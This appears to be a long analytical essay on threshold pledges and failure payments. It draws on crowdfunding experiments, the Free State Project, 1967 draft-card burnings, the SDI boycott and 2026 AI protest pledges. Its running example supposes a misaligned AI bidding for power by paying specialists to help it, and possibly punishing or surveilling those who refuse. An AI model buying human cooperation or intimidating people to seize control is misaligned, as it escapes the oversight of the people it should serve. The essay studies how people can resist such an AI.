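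The light is worth 1.2 to the two of them and costs 1, so their joint gain from building it is also 0.2. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, state that in general, if the pot is no larger than the good's net value, in every equilibrium the group gets the good and nobody collects from the pot. In an earlier version of the theory, Zubrickas (2013), in *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, found that with one particular size of pot there is only one equilibrium, in which everyone pays the same proportion of what the good is worth to them. Economists call these charges Lindahl prices, and many people would find them fair. But an organiser has to know what the good is worth to the whole group to choose that size.

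Each specialist either refuses or doesn't, so the signers would share the pot equally if the pledge failed. With a pot of 18 and a threshold of K = 10, a lone signer would get 18 and nine signers would get 2 each. The reward is largest when few others sign, which is when a frightened specialist most needs it, and the funder never owes more than 18.

If there is a running tally, a pot doesn't stop people from waiting until the deadline. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) suggests giving early contributors a larger share of the pot. An organiser could do the same for early signers, who also take the greater risk.

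### Who would pay for a refusal?

Tabarrok's organiser accepts the risk of paying F because he hopes to collect S, but a refusal pledge has no buyer and brings in no revenue. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), an essay by someone trying to build a website for these contracts, suggests that an investor or advertiser could put up the money for F in return for a share of the funds raised. That wouldn't work for a refusal pledge, which raises no funds.

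The failure payments would have to come from someone who wants the AI to fail. An and colleagues compare organisers who have a stake in the outcome with those who don't. In their simplest case, a good costs 1, and its value to each of two people is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a failure payment, they get the good two times in nine. If the price and the failure payment are both one half, they get it half the time, but an organiser who doesn't value the good loses about 0.21 on average. In their simulations with 10 and 100 people, such an organiser always loses money, but one who values the good at its cost gains overall.

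A government could have a stake of this kind, and so could an AI company that doesn't want one of its own systems to take over. With K = 10 and F = 5, the funder would pay at most 45, if nine specialists signed and one held out. The ten specialists get a total of 1,000 if they all refuse and 200 if they all help, so even a funder who cared only about them should find the offer cheap. Possible funders may each wait for another to pay, which is free riding again, but the pledge needs only one of them.

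### When the payment has to fall due

The signers also have to believe they will be paid. Tabarrok assumes courts can enforce the contract, and says the organiser pays for the same reason lotteries pay prizes after selling tickets. Relying on this is reasonable when the pledge funds a dike, but less so when the funder may be about to lose a struggle for power.

In the specialists' example, if the pledge lapses, they all help the AI and it wins. So if F fell due only once the outcome was known, it would always fall due under the AI's rule. The funder might no longer exist or be free to pay, and there might be no court that could force it to. A specialist who expected this would treat F as worthless, so F would give nobody a new reason to sign.

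Whether the pledge has reached its threshold is known as soon as signing closes, so F can fall due then, while banks and courts still work. Before anyone signed, the funder would deposit (K − 1)F, the most it could owe, in escrow with a third party. At the deadline, the third party would count the signatures and either pay the signers immediately if the pledge had failed or return the money to the funder if it had succeeded.

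This works only if the AI's offer stays open until after the deadline. If the AI might withdraw it sooner, a signer who waits risks losing 20, and F must also make up for that risk. Someone who expects money to become useless soon after the AI wins will care less about F, even if it arrives promptly. But the AI's 20 has the same weakness, since the AI pays it in advance, so anyone the AI can tempt with money should find F tempting too.

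Once the pledge takes effect, the deposit goes back to the funder. F then gives the signers no reason to keep their word.

### Signing in the hope that the pledge fails

A failure payment can also attract people who don't want the pledge to succeed. In An and colleagues' two-person case, people sign if they value the good at more than about 0.29, although each must pay 0.5 if both sign. About a fifth of people value it between these figures, and they sign hoping to collect the failure payment.

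The asteroid essay argues that such speculators are useful. If a project is behind its target, they will pledge in the hope of collecting the bonus, and their pledges bring the target closer. This makes sense for pledges of money, because a speculator who wrongly bets that the project will fail has to pay like everyone else.

A speculator who signs a refusal pledge is more dangerous. A specialist might gain only 10 from the AI's defeat instead of 100, perhaps because she would quite like the AI to be in charge. With K = 10 and F = 5, she gets 25 if she signs and the pledge lapses, 10 if it takes effect and she keeps it, and 20 if she stays out. Signing is the better choice for her if she thinks the chance that all nine others will sign is below one in three. If they all sign, she has promised to give up 20 for something worth 10 to her. She paid no deposit, so she can break her promise without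 losing one. The payment F has then helped the pledge reach its threshold by attracting one of the people least likely to keep it.

A larger F attracts more signers like her, and it can also make sincere signers want the pledge to fail. If F is above 80, even a specialist who gains 100 from the AI's defeat would rather see the pledge lapse and collect 20 + F. She would lose F if she refused to sign, but she could try to talk a colleague out of signing. If F is above about 89, the ten would do better as a group if one of them stayed out and the others shared their payments with him. The thousand people would need an F of 175, which is far above both limits.

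So F should be small, and a small F is enough for a pledge with K = 10. That threshold also leaves some room for insincere signers, because three of the ten can break their word without changing the result. But an organiser can't tell from ten signatures whether three or six came from people who wanted the payment.

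## Do thresholds and failure payments raise more money in practice?

Thresholds and failure payments usually raise more money, but less reliably than the theory predicts. In the simplest version of Tabarrok's model, everybody signs and the organiser never has to make a failure payment. In experiments, groups often miss the threshold even when a project is worth twice its cost to them, and the organiser then has to pay.

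Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students raise small sums for imaginary projects. Experimenters usually call a failure payment a refund bonus.

### The threshold and the refund on their own

Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, review earlier experiments and report that people tend to give more with a money-back guarantee than in response to an open-ended appeal. Because the guarantee requires a threshold, this comparison can't separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the threshold. Even with the guarantee, people don't offer everything a project is worth to them.

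The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment at Purdue University, reported in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, known only to them, so it was worth about 600 to the group. Students could see each contribution as it arrived and could add more, but they couldn't withdraw money. If the group fell short, everyone got a refund. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one real dollar, so an equal share of the cost was 60 cents. Students earned $26.25 on average for the whole session.

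With only a threshold and a refund, the groups funded 74 of 170 projects (43.5 per cent). When they failed, they fell short by 86 on average, and more than a fifth of the students gave nothing. The groups that succeeded had raised about 209 by halfway, compared with about 129 for those that failed. Students were less likely to contribute in the second minute if the others had been slow to contribute in the first.

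In Cason and colleagues' model, early contributions shouldn't affect the chance of success, because the refund means nobody has given anything up yet. They think the students were cooperating conditionally, giving more when they saw others contribute. This closely resembles the assurance problem.

Showing contributors a running total may help groups reach the threshold. In the first experiment on refund bonuses, which Cason and Zubrickas ran in 2017, everyone had to choose a contribution at the same moment. Without a bonus, groups of ten in that experiment succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, according to Cason and Zubrickas (2019), *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*. For the 2019 paper, they gave 12 new groups of ten two minutes to contribute and showed them a running total. The success rate for a single project without a bonus was 58 per cent. The experiments differed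 in other ways, so the running total may not explain the whole increase.

The rate fell to 30 per cent when groups had two projects to choose from. The groups had enough money to fund both, so the difficulty seems to have been coordination. The rival project always offered a bonus, which may have attracted some contributions, but the size of the bonus made no clear difference. Rival pledges might undermine a joint refusal in the same way, even though a specialist can sign more than one.

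### What a failure payment adds

Cason and colleagues also tested failure payments worth 20 per cent of each person's contributions. One scheme counted all contributions, and another counted only those made in the first minute.

| Failure payment | Projects funded | Average shortfall when the group failed | Average payout per project, including successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
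| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of first-minute contributions | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both payments clearly raised the success rate, but the difference between them could be due to chance. In all three cases, the success rate fell over the session as students learned to hold back until the last few seconds.

Cason and colleagues also recorded when a project first came within one person's reach, meaning somebody would gain by paying the whole remainder alone. Without a failure payment, 65 per cent of projects got that far. With one, 94 per cent did under the any-time scheme and 89 per cent under the early scheme. Of the projects that came within reach, groups funded about 67 per cent without a payment, 65 per cent with the any-time payment and 75 per cent with the early payment. So the payment mostly helped groups get close to the target, and did much less to settle who should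 pay the rest. Tabarrok's theory predicts this when not everyone has to contribute.

The any-time payment also encouraged people to wait. Half the projects that came within reach did so in the last 10 of the 120 seconds, which left almost no time to finish. Under the early scheme, the typical time was 58 seconds. Students kept contributing after the early payment expired, presumably because they could see that the project was going well. *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (Damle and Gujar, 2024) suggests that contributors update their beliefs about success as a campaign goes on, and proves that under some conditions they will then contribute as soon as they arrive. Its evidence from the Purdue data is only illustrative, a plot of two randomly chosen students.

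In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) tested fixed payments instead. Groups of five to seven students, who earned about $24 each, could fund up to six units of a good. Each unit cost 10 per person and was worth less than the one before. In one scheme, if a unit wasn't funded, anyone who had offered at least 14 towards it got a refund plus another 14. This raised the success rate for the first unit from 80 to 95 per cent, and for the second from 53 to 77 per cent. A payment of 10 made no significant difference to either rate.

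The payment seems to have worked partly by suggesting how much to give. When the payment was 10, about 47 per cent of contributions were exactly 10, compared with 17 per cent when there was no payment. When it was 14, about 35 per cent were exactly 14. Li and colleagues think this is the main reason the payment helped. A suggested amount wouldn't help the ten specialists, because they have no amount to choose.

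The newer study of owners deciding whether to sell, which Marginal Revolution summarised in 2026, is closer to the specialists' situation because each owner made a yes-or-no choice. By the second half of the sessions, owners agreed to sell 35 per cent more often with a failure payment than without one, and they met the threshold nearly twice as often. This is encouraging for a pledge with K = 7, where three specialists can hold out and keep the AI's 20. But the owners had many rounds to learn how the payment worked, and the specialists may have only one.

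Much of the evidence comes from Tabarrok and Zubrickas, who tested contracts they had devised themselves. Li, Liu and Swallow, a separate team, also found that payments helped, although they say the 2017 results gave no strong support for refund bonuses in general.

### When the payment isn't worth its cost

In their 2019 experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that a bonus paid on failure helped only when two projects were competing. With a single project, groups did about as well without the bonus. A 10 per cent bonus reduced the net return, meaning the group's gains from funded projects minus the bonuses paid on failed ones, from about 192 to 129. A failure payment might therefore add little if there is just one pledge and everybody can see the tally.

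In the 2017 experiment, which used bonuses of 25, 50 and 75 per cent, groups funded fewer projects when the bonus was very high. People who could collect a large sum if a project failed had less reason to prevent failure, as the ten specialists would have if F were above 80.

A payment can raise the success rate and still leave the organiser with less money. Cason and colleagues calculate what an organiser at Purdue would have made if he had set the target of 300 about 10 per cent above the project's real cost and kept the difference. He would have averaged 15.4 per project without a bonus and 3.1 with the any-time bonus, because the extra successes would have brought in about 9 while the payouts would have cost about 21. With the early bonus he would have made 16.4, which is too close to 15.4 to count as a gain. At a margin of 20 per cent, the early bonus looked better than no bonus (31.8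 against 25.4), but the any-time bonus still earned him less than no bonus.

Cason and colleagues tried five other schemes on a smaller scale. The groups funded between 48 and 63 per cent of their projects, but at the 10 per cent margin only one scheme, which paid a fixed 6 to the first five people who gave at least 50, would have earned the organiser more than offering nothing. In Liu and colleagues' tests of fixed payments, four of the five schemes left the provider with a loss, although all five increased the total gains to everyone involved.

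A crowdfunding platform could spread the cost of bonuses over many projects. Cason and Zubrickas estimate that a platform charging the usual 5 per cent fee on successful projects would need to more than double it, adding 6.2 percentage points, to pay for a 10 per cent bonus. Their own figures seem to give 6.9 points.

A government that offered failure payments to get specialists to refuse an AI wouldn't be seeking a profit, but it should expect to have to pay sometimes. At Purdue, groups missed the target on a third or more of the projects that offered a 20 per cent bonus, even though all of those projects were worth funding.

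### Outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues also tried failure payments on real donors. In April and May 2014, they wrote to 2,000 households in Rhode Island to raise money for delaying the harvest of a ten-acre hayfield, so that bobolinks (a grassland bird) could finish nesting. All the letters promised a refund if the appeal fell short, and some promised an extra $20 or $40 in that case to anyone who had given at least a stated minimum.

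About a quarter of the letters never arrived. Sixty-six people gave a total of $4,377, 42 per cent of it from past donors. The failure payment did not significantly change how many people gave, but each of the five versions of the letter had only about 13 donors, too few to show whether the payment works. Some people told the researchers that the offer was unexpected, and Liu and colleagues suspect that donors may wonder why a charity would pay them if its project failed. They suggest presenting the money as a patron's thanks for trying. A specialist might be even more suspicious of such a payment, since the AI is offering her money too.

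Dominant assurance contracts are rarely used, though a few small organisers have tried them. One blogger asked ten people for $20 each towards a book review, and promised to send each contributor $25 back if fewer than ten paid. Nine paid, so he lost $45. Each of the nine stood to gain $5 if nobody else paid, and so had no reason to look for a tenth person unless the review was worth more than $25 to them. An enthusiast for these contracts knew of only four real attempts, one of which apparently succeeded. That is too few to say much about how well the contracts work.

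Ordinary assurance contracts are much more common, thanks to crowdfunding. On Kickstarter, a project's organiser sets a funding target and a deadline, and backers pay only if pledges reach the target in time. Tabarrok argues in *Better Crowdfunding* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that good projects can easily fail under this rule because people doubt that others will contribute.

Kickstarter's record up to October 2018 fits this argument but doesn't prove it. According to Cason and Zubrickas, the site had launched 420,650 projects, and about 36 per cent had succeeded. Of the failures, 21 per cent raised nothing and another 63 per cent raised no more than a fifth of their target. Only the remaining 16 per cent raised more than a fifth and still failed, so nearly four in five of the projects that passed that point went on to reach the full amount.

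Projects that people like attract money both early and late, so giving a project the first fifth of its goal won't necessarily make it succeed. Many of the projects that failed on Kickstarter were probably things nobody wanted. At Purdue, by contrast, every project was worth funding, and without a bonus the groups still funded fewer than half. So some of Kickstarter's failures were probably good projects whose potential backers didn't expect enough others to pledge, but we can't tell how many from the totals.

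Organisers often get their early money from people they know. Cason and colleagues cite a finding that a founder with ten times as many Facebook friends has twice the chance of success. They also quote Benjamin Franklin's fundraising advice to ask the people who are certain to give first, then show their names to those who are unsure. Franklin refused to share his own list of generous people because he thought too many requests would annoy them. The ten specialists could start with the people most certain to sign, then show the others a count of signatures instead of a list of names, because the AI might see the list.

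Damle and Gujar cite evidence that projects with longer campaigns are less likely to be funded, although this may be because weak projects ask for more time. A refusal pledge probably needs a short deadline anyway, because the AI may withdraw its offer or find other helpers.

Failure payments might also help backers judge which projects are good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2025) that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, and one of their experiments supports this. A specialist could likewise take an offer of F as a sign that the funder expects enough signatures. The sign would be weaker if the funder were a government, which might offer F because it feared the pledge would fail.

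A threshold protects backers from paying towards a project that raises too little money, but not from an organiser who takes the money and neglects the work. Cason and colleagues say that economists need to study how refund bonuses affect the organiser's temptation to do this. In a refusal pledge, the signers themselves have to do what was promised, so each is in the position of both backer and organiser.

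### What carries over to a refusal

The experiments support letting people see the tally of signatures, at least once it has started to grow. They also give an organiser who offers a failure payment reason to consider limiting it to early signers. At Purdue, this limit cut the average payout by about 40 per cent without reducing the success rate.

The payment should also be modest. A specialist who refuses gives up 20, so a payment of 20 per cent of that, the rate used at Purdue, would be 4. With K = 10, the funder would owe at most 36. This is only a rough guide, because a typical contributor at Purdue stood to collect about 12 cents if the project failed, and it is hard to know from that how much someone would want for signing a pledge against an AI that might punish her.

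Contributors in these experiments got their money back if a project failed, and nobody punished them for having offered it. The specialists, by contrast, can lose 30 if they refuse and the AI wins, and the AI might punish them even for a pledge that lapsed. The success rates above therefore probably overstate how often a pledge of this kind would succeed.

A group raising money can also rescue a project that is slightly short, because one keen person can pay the difference. Each specialist can sign a pledge only once, so if it needs seven signatures and has six, the most determined of the six can only try to persuade someone else. Failure payments were good at getting the Purdue groups close to their target, but getting close helps less when nobody can make up the difference alone.

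A pledge of money is also much easier to enforce than a pledge to refuse an offer. A backer pays once, through a platform that already has her card details, and the students at Purdue couldn't withdraw a contribution after making it, so a group that reached its target had the money. When the seventh specialist signs, the group has only promises, and each signer can still accept the offer.

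## Do people keep a threshold pledge when it demands action?

Many people probably don't keep a threshold pledge if the action is burdensome and they can put it off. In the clearest case, 20,000 people promised to move to New Hampshire once that many had signed. About 2,000 had moved by the time the 20,000th person signed, and the organisers expected only about 6,000 more to follow.

Nobody can enforce a pledge to move house the way a crowdfunding platform charges a backer's card. Two other American pledges also relied on people to make a personal sacrifice. In 1967 young men promised to burn their draft cards, and in 1985 scientists began promising to refuse money for missile-defence research. Neither case clearly shows whether people keep threshold pledges, because the young men never reached their threshold and the scientists didn't have one.

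| | Moving to New Hampshire | Burning draft cards | Refusing missile-defence money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20,000 | 500 | None |
| People committed | 20,000 by February 2016 | About 57 the night before | About 6,500 by May 1986 |
| What they had to do | Move within five years | Burn a card on a set day | Go on refusing funds |
| People who acted | About 2,000 before the pledge took effect | About 158, many of whom had never pledged | Unknown |

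### Moving to New Hampshire

In 2001 Jason Sorens, a graduate student at Yale, wrote an essay arguing that 20,000 committed activists could make a small state much freer if they all moved there. The essay led to the Free State Project, and people began signing up before it had chosen a state. It chose New Hampshire from ten candidates after 5,000 people had signed, according to The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016).

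Signers of the Free State Project's pledge stated their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the project reaching 20,000 signers (Early, 2016, *Free State Project reaches milestone*). The project reached that number in February 2016. Motherboard (2016) reported that the five years would run from 3 February, which put the deadline in February 2021.

The project's president, Carla Gericke, said that over 2,000 people had already moved, while The Dartmouth put the number at just under 2,000. They all moved before the pledge required them to. Some may have moved as part of a separate drive, described in Reason's *Free State Update*, which signed up 1,000 people to move within two years however long the main count took.

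According to a 2016 article on the Cato Institute's website, the organisers expected another 6,000 libertarians to move. If they all did, and if everyone who moved had signed the pledge, about 8,000 of the 20,000 signers, or 40 per cent, would have kept their word. That share relies on a forecast made at the start of the five years by organisers who had reason to sound hopeful, so the true share may well have been lower.

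The delay probably accounts for much of the gap. Someone who signed at 25 in the first year would have been about 40 when the pledge took effect and 45 at the deadline. By then she might have had a job, a mortgage and children at school in another state. The wording also contributed, since signers stated an intention, which is easier to give up than a promise. Once the pledge had taken effect, the Free State Project still had to persuade people who had already signed, and it described its remaining task as attracting more participants and inspiring signers to move.

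Sorens wanted 20,000 people to move, but the threshold counted signatures. If only 40 per cent of signers move, the project needs 50,000 signatures to get 20,000 movers. At the project's average pace up to 2016, collecting that many would have taken about 36 years, and the longer wait would presumably have made the early signers even less likely to move.

The project still had some success, with about a dozen and a half of the early movers sitting in the state's House of Representatives by 2016. Each new arrival can vote, campaign or run for office, even if the other 19,999 never come. Partial participation doesn't help the ten specialists, because six refusals do no more to stop the AI than none.

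### Burning draft cards

In 1967 the law required American men of draft age to carry a card showing that they had registered. Anyone who destroyed his card risked up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. That March, five men in Ithaca, New York, called on others to pledge to burn their cards at a peace march in Manhattan on 15 April. The pledge would bind nobody until 500 people had made it. The five men reasoned that the more people took part, the harder it would be for the government to prosecute them. Mobilizer's *400,000 Americans* (1967), a booklet that volunteers printed in Ithaca after the march, reproduces part of the call.

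This is the assurance problem again, because people who act in too small a group run a high risk of prison. If a government prosecutes ten burners at random, each burner's chance of being prosecuted is one in ten if there are 100 of them and one in fifty if there are 500.

The organisers fell far short of 500. The writer Paul Goodman, who supported them and watched the burning, explained that May in The New York Review of Books that most radical students thought it foolish to take such a risk while the movement was weak, and preferred to rely on their student deferments for safety. A week before the march, its organising committee also turned against the plan, apparently because some labour unions and the anti-war campaigner Benjamin Spock had threatened to withdraw if anyone broke the law.

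On the night before the march, the organisers held a meeting to find out how many people would burn their cards. There were 57, and Goodman writes that they "would do it anyway". Kirkpatrick Sale's *Spring 1967*, a chapter of his history of Students for a Democratic Society, also puts the number at no more than fifty or sixty. Neither account mentions a new, lower threshold. The organisers seem to have dropped the condition, and Goodman says a dozen of them had planned to burn their cards whatever happened.

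The next morning, about a hundred men burned their cards in Central Park. Others then came forward from the crowd, and the man holding the burning coffee can counted past 150. According to Mobilizer, most of those who joined from the crowd had not pledged beforehand.

Nobody knows the exact total. The participants accepted a friend's count of 158, while the FBI estimated 175 to 185. Some men burned two cards, and others burned half a card and gave the rest to a girlfriend or wife. Time's *Protest Burning Issue* put the number at only about 75 and claimed that many of them had burned scraps of notepaper and still had their cards. But a man who still had a card might have burned a different one, since some men carried two.

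If the participants' figure is right, about a hundred more people burned their cards than had committed to it the night before. As in Granovetter's riot model, a man who wouldn't act with 50 others might act with 100, and in the park he could see the hundred for himself. Read strictly, the pledge left everyone free to go home, and the burning went ahead only because a few dozen people ignored the unmet condition.

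Signing may also have been nearly as frightening as burning a draft card. A pledge put a man's name on paper weeks in advance, and Cornell's student government tried to stop people collecting pledges on campus because it considered the pledges illegal. Someone who burned his card in a crowd was harder to trace. Bruce Dancis, the Cornell student who coordinated the pledges, wrote to supporters three days after the march that the chaos would make it difficult for the FBI to identify many of the people who had burned their cards. A low count of signatures may therefore reflect reluctance to be on a list rather than unwillingness to act.

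The FBI identified some burners from photographs. Within four days it arrested Gary Rader, an army reservist who had burned his card in uniform. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June, another burner, Martin Jezer, wrote that the FBI had visited most of the burners but the government had so far charged only Rader.

Dancis did go to prison, for about 19 months, but for an earlier act. Roberts and Dancis recount in *Home Front* that he tore up his own draft card in front of a crowd at Cornell in December 1966. In Fifth Estate's *Draft Card Burning to Stop Vietnam War* (2017), he says the government singled out ringleaders like him and never prosecuted 90 per cent of the people who broke the draft law. Acting in large numbers therefore seems to have protected most of those who joined in, but not Dancis, who organised them. An AI that wanted to break up a pledge might also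 target its organiser, who therefore needs more protection than the other signers.

Dancis hoped that mass resistance would fill the jails and end the war quickly. *Saying no* (Westbrook, 2014), a review of his memoir, notes that he admits it fell far short.

### Refusing missile-defence money

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, was President Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. It offered universities research money, and some scientists organised a boycott. In mid-June 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright began circulating a petition among Cornell's faculty, as Physics Today reported the next month. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois.

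In the wording that the American Physical Society reproduces, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. That wording did not make the promise depend on how many others signed, so the boycott was a collective refusal, not an assurance contract.

It attracted far more people than the draft-card pledge. By October 1985 it had spread to more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The following May, the organisers announced 6,500 signatures, from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut later gave a total of nearly 7,000 in *Say No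 to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

The boycott probably didn't need a threshold, because a scientist lost little by refusing alone. She gave up a possible grant but didn't face prison, and refusing in a small group was no more dangerous than refusing in a large one. Many signers may not have wanted the money anyway. A survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, reported in Physics Today (1986), found that they opposed SDI by nearly two to one.

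This makes it hard to tell how reliably signers would keep the pledge when it required them to give something up. The published figures count people who signed, not people who later turned down money, and a signer who never wanted a grant would have kept the pledge without any effort. Signers who lost their other funding would be the informative cases, but the totals don't show what they did.

A breach would have been fairly easy to notice, since colleagues in a department tend to know who pays for whose laboratory. Their disapproval might have kept some signers to their word, but it could also have been unfair to people who disagreed. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues.

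Even if every signer kept the pledge, the programme could find other researchers. Its university research office received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists soon after it began recruiting in the spring of 1985. At Cornell, where one of the petitions began, SDI funded the electrical engineer J.R. Shealy's work on growing semiconductor crystals. Charles explains in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that, for Shealy, the programme wasn't about shooting down missiles. Joseph Ballantyne, a Cornell vice-president, told Physics Today that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do SDI work. He believed that some opponents had considered seeking a campus ban but backed off.

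A threshold wouldn't have solved this problem. The programme could do without most of the best physicists as long as it had enough competent people, so a boycott could have stopped it only by including nearly everyone able to do the work. A misaligned AI that can find helpers outside the group of ten has the same advantage.

But the organisers also wanted to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting SDI. Thousands of signatures from experts could help with that even if the research went ahead. Refusing an AI that is already bidding for power has no such second use, unless someone else can still be persuaded to stop it.

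### From signing to acting

The draft-card burners had about six weeks between the call and the act, while the first people who pledged to move to New Hampshire had nearly 20 years between signing and the deadline. The shorter wait probably helped, but moving house also takes much more effort than burning a card, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in follow-through came from the delay. The specialists could start refusing the day signing closed, but they would have to keep refusing.

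Burning a card is more like paying money than refusing an offer, because a man who had burned his card had done what he promised and couldn't easily go back on it. He could still get another card. Dancis tore up his first in December and burned a new one in April. A pledge against an AI might be easier to keep if it asked for a single act of this kind, such as giving up the access that the AI needs, instead of a long series of refusals.

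People also don't have to know each other to act together. The day after the march, Goodman attended a meeting of about twenty burners, most of them strangers who often didn't know each other's names. They still agreed unanimously to help anyone the government arrested. But they had seen one another take the same risk. Someone who had signed up to move to New Hampshire and was still living in Ohio couldn't easily tell whether the other signers were preparing to move, and few of them would have noticed if she wasn't.

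Seeing others burn their draft cards encouraged more men to come forward, but the public burning also let the FBI take photographs. Ideally, the specialists could check on each other without the AI being able to watch them, which is difficult if the AI is good at surveillance and some of the signers may be working for it.

The draft-card burners were closest to the specialists' position, because nobody would have penalised a man for breaking his pledge, but the government could have jailed him for keeping it. Some people acted anyway, which suggests that conviction can sometimes substitute for a penalty. They were a very committed minority, though, and the government had to prove its case in court and could imprison them for five years at most. An AI that had taken power might not accept either limit.

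None of this gives a reliable estimate of how many specialists would keep their word, but that number strongly affects whether enough of them would refuse. Suppose all ten sign and each independently keeps the pledge with probability 0.4, roughly the rate the Free State organisers expected of their signers. At least seven would then refuse only about 5 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.9, at least seven would refuse about 99 per cent of the time. But if only seven sign, all seven must refuse, and even at 0.9 they would do so only 48 per cent of the time.

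## What threshold pledges have been tried over AI development?

Threshold pledges over AI development haven't got far. One, for a march on Washington, had reached about 1 per cent of its threshold by the end of May 2026. Another, for a walkout by AI researchers, was only a proposal, and its author hoped somebody else would run it. Protesters have also asked the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all their rivals pause too, but none of those who replied has promised to.

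Companies and their staff signed many other documents in 2026, but most were requests to the government or promises that a company made without waiting for a set number of others to join.

| | What signers promise | What sets it off | Threshold pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March on Washington | To attend | 100,000 pledges | Yes |
| Researchers' walkout | To stop making AI more capable for some months | Enough signers at every leading company | Yes, but only proposed |
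| Conditional pause | To pause development | Every other major company credibly pausing | Nearly, but no company has promised it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing; it is a request | Nothing | No |
| Outside evaluators | To let them work inside the company | Nothing; Anthropic went first | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | No reported number | No |

### A march for 100,000 people

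The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, invites people to pledge to march in Washington for such a treaty. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can "send the wrong message". If too few people pledge, they will try something else.

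The pledge had 711 signers when the page's designer promoted it online in early 2026. The designer hoped that at 1,000, people might start to believe in the march and sign up faster. By 31 May the pledge had 1,056 signers, and 1,896 people had signed up for news. Growth up to then was roughly 100 pledges a month, and at that pace the march would be about 80 years away. It would come sooner if growth accelerated, but there was little sign of that by the end of May. MIRI was still inviting pledges in August.

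Signers leave an email address, and the organisers mention no deposit or penalty. One early supporter entered the same details twice and did not know whether the site had counted both. The organisers aim to give at least a month's notice of the date, but another reader objected that they would still be free on fewer than half of all days. The designer expected most signers to mean only that they would honestly try to come. The Free State organisers expected 40 per cent of their signers to move. If the same share came to the march, 100,000 pledges would bring 40,000 people.

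Supporters disagree about whether the threshold should be lower. One suggested 10,000, arguing that a march of that size would attract attention and the next might draw 15,000. The same supporter cited the 2011 Moscow protests, where a second rally drew about twice as many people as the first because people had seen that it was safe to attend. Another pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate started with one girl.

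The designer replied that the first Moscow rally had at least 50,000 people. The designer thought recruiting 100,000 marchers would take about as much work as recruiting 10,000, because even 10,000 would mean reaching well beyond the people who already worry about AI safety. Either march would also mean asking famous people for favours, which the designer wanted to do only once. One supporter was willing to fly to Washington to join 100,000 people, but not 10,000.

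Smaller marches have gone ahead without a threshold. A separate campaign, Stop the AI Race, drew a crowd in the "low hundreds" in San Francisco on 11 July, according to Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported only dozens on 17 September, and HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* (2026) reported about a hundred in November, alongside rallies in some twenty other cities. These marches got news coverage, so small marches have some use. But people who favour starting small would expect crowds to grow from one march to the next, and the San Francisco crowds didn't grow steadily. The comparison is rough because the September march was on a working day and the demands had changed.

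An organiser could also let each signer choose their own threshold. Suppose 5,000 people would join a march of any size, another 10,000 would join if at least 10,000 came, and 20,000 more would join only if 100,000 came. With a single threshold of 100,000, all 35,000 could sign and nobody would march. If signers chose their own thresholds, 15,000 would march. Supporters of the Washington march suggested something similar, with smaller pledges for individual cities.

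Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* (2026) invited people to walk out on a set date, 20 October, rather than once enough people had pledged to join. People can plan around a date, but it doesn't assure them that anyone else will come.

### A walkout by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a walkout in which signers could lose their jobs, whereas marching in Washington would require little more than a journey from most signers. Each employee who signed would agree to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, provided that enough employees at every leading company had signed too. The proposal doesn't specify how many months the walkout would last or how many employees would have to sign. Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do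 anything except safety research.

The author suspects that many researchers carry on with work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. This is the assurance problem, and the pledge is a sensible response to it. But the threshold is demanding because it must be met separately at each of seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek). As with the seven specialists who must all refuse, if each company had a 90 per cent chance of reaching its number, all seven would do so only 48 per cent of the time.

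Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies, would raise the chance to 59 per cent. The other researchers might then refuse to sign, because two competitors would carry on while they stopped. One reader of the proposal estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join.

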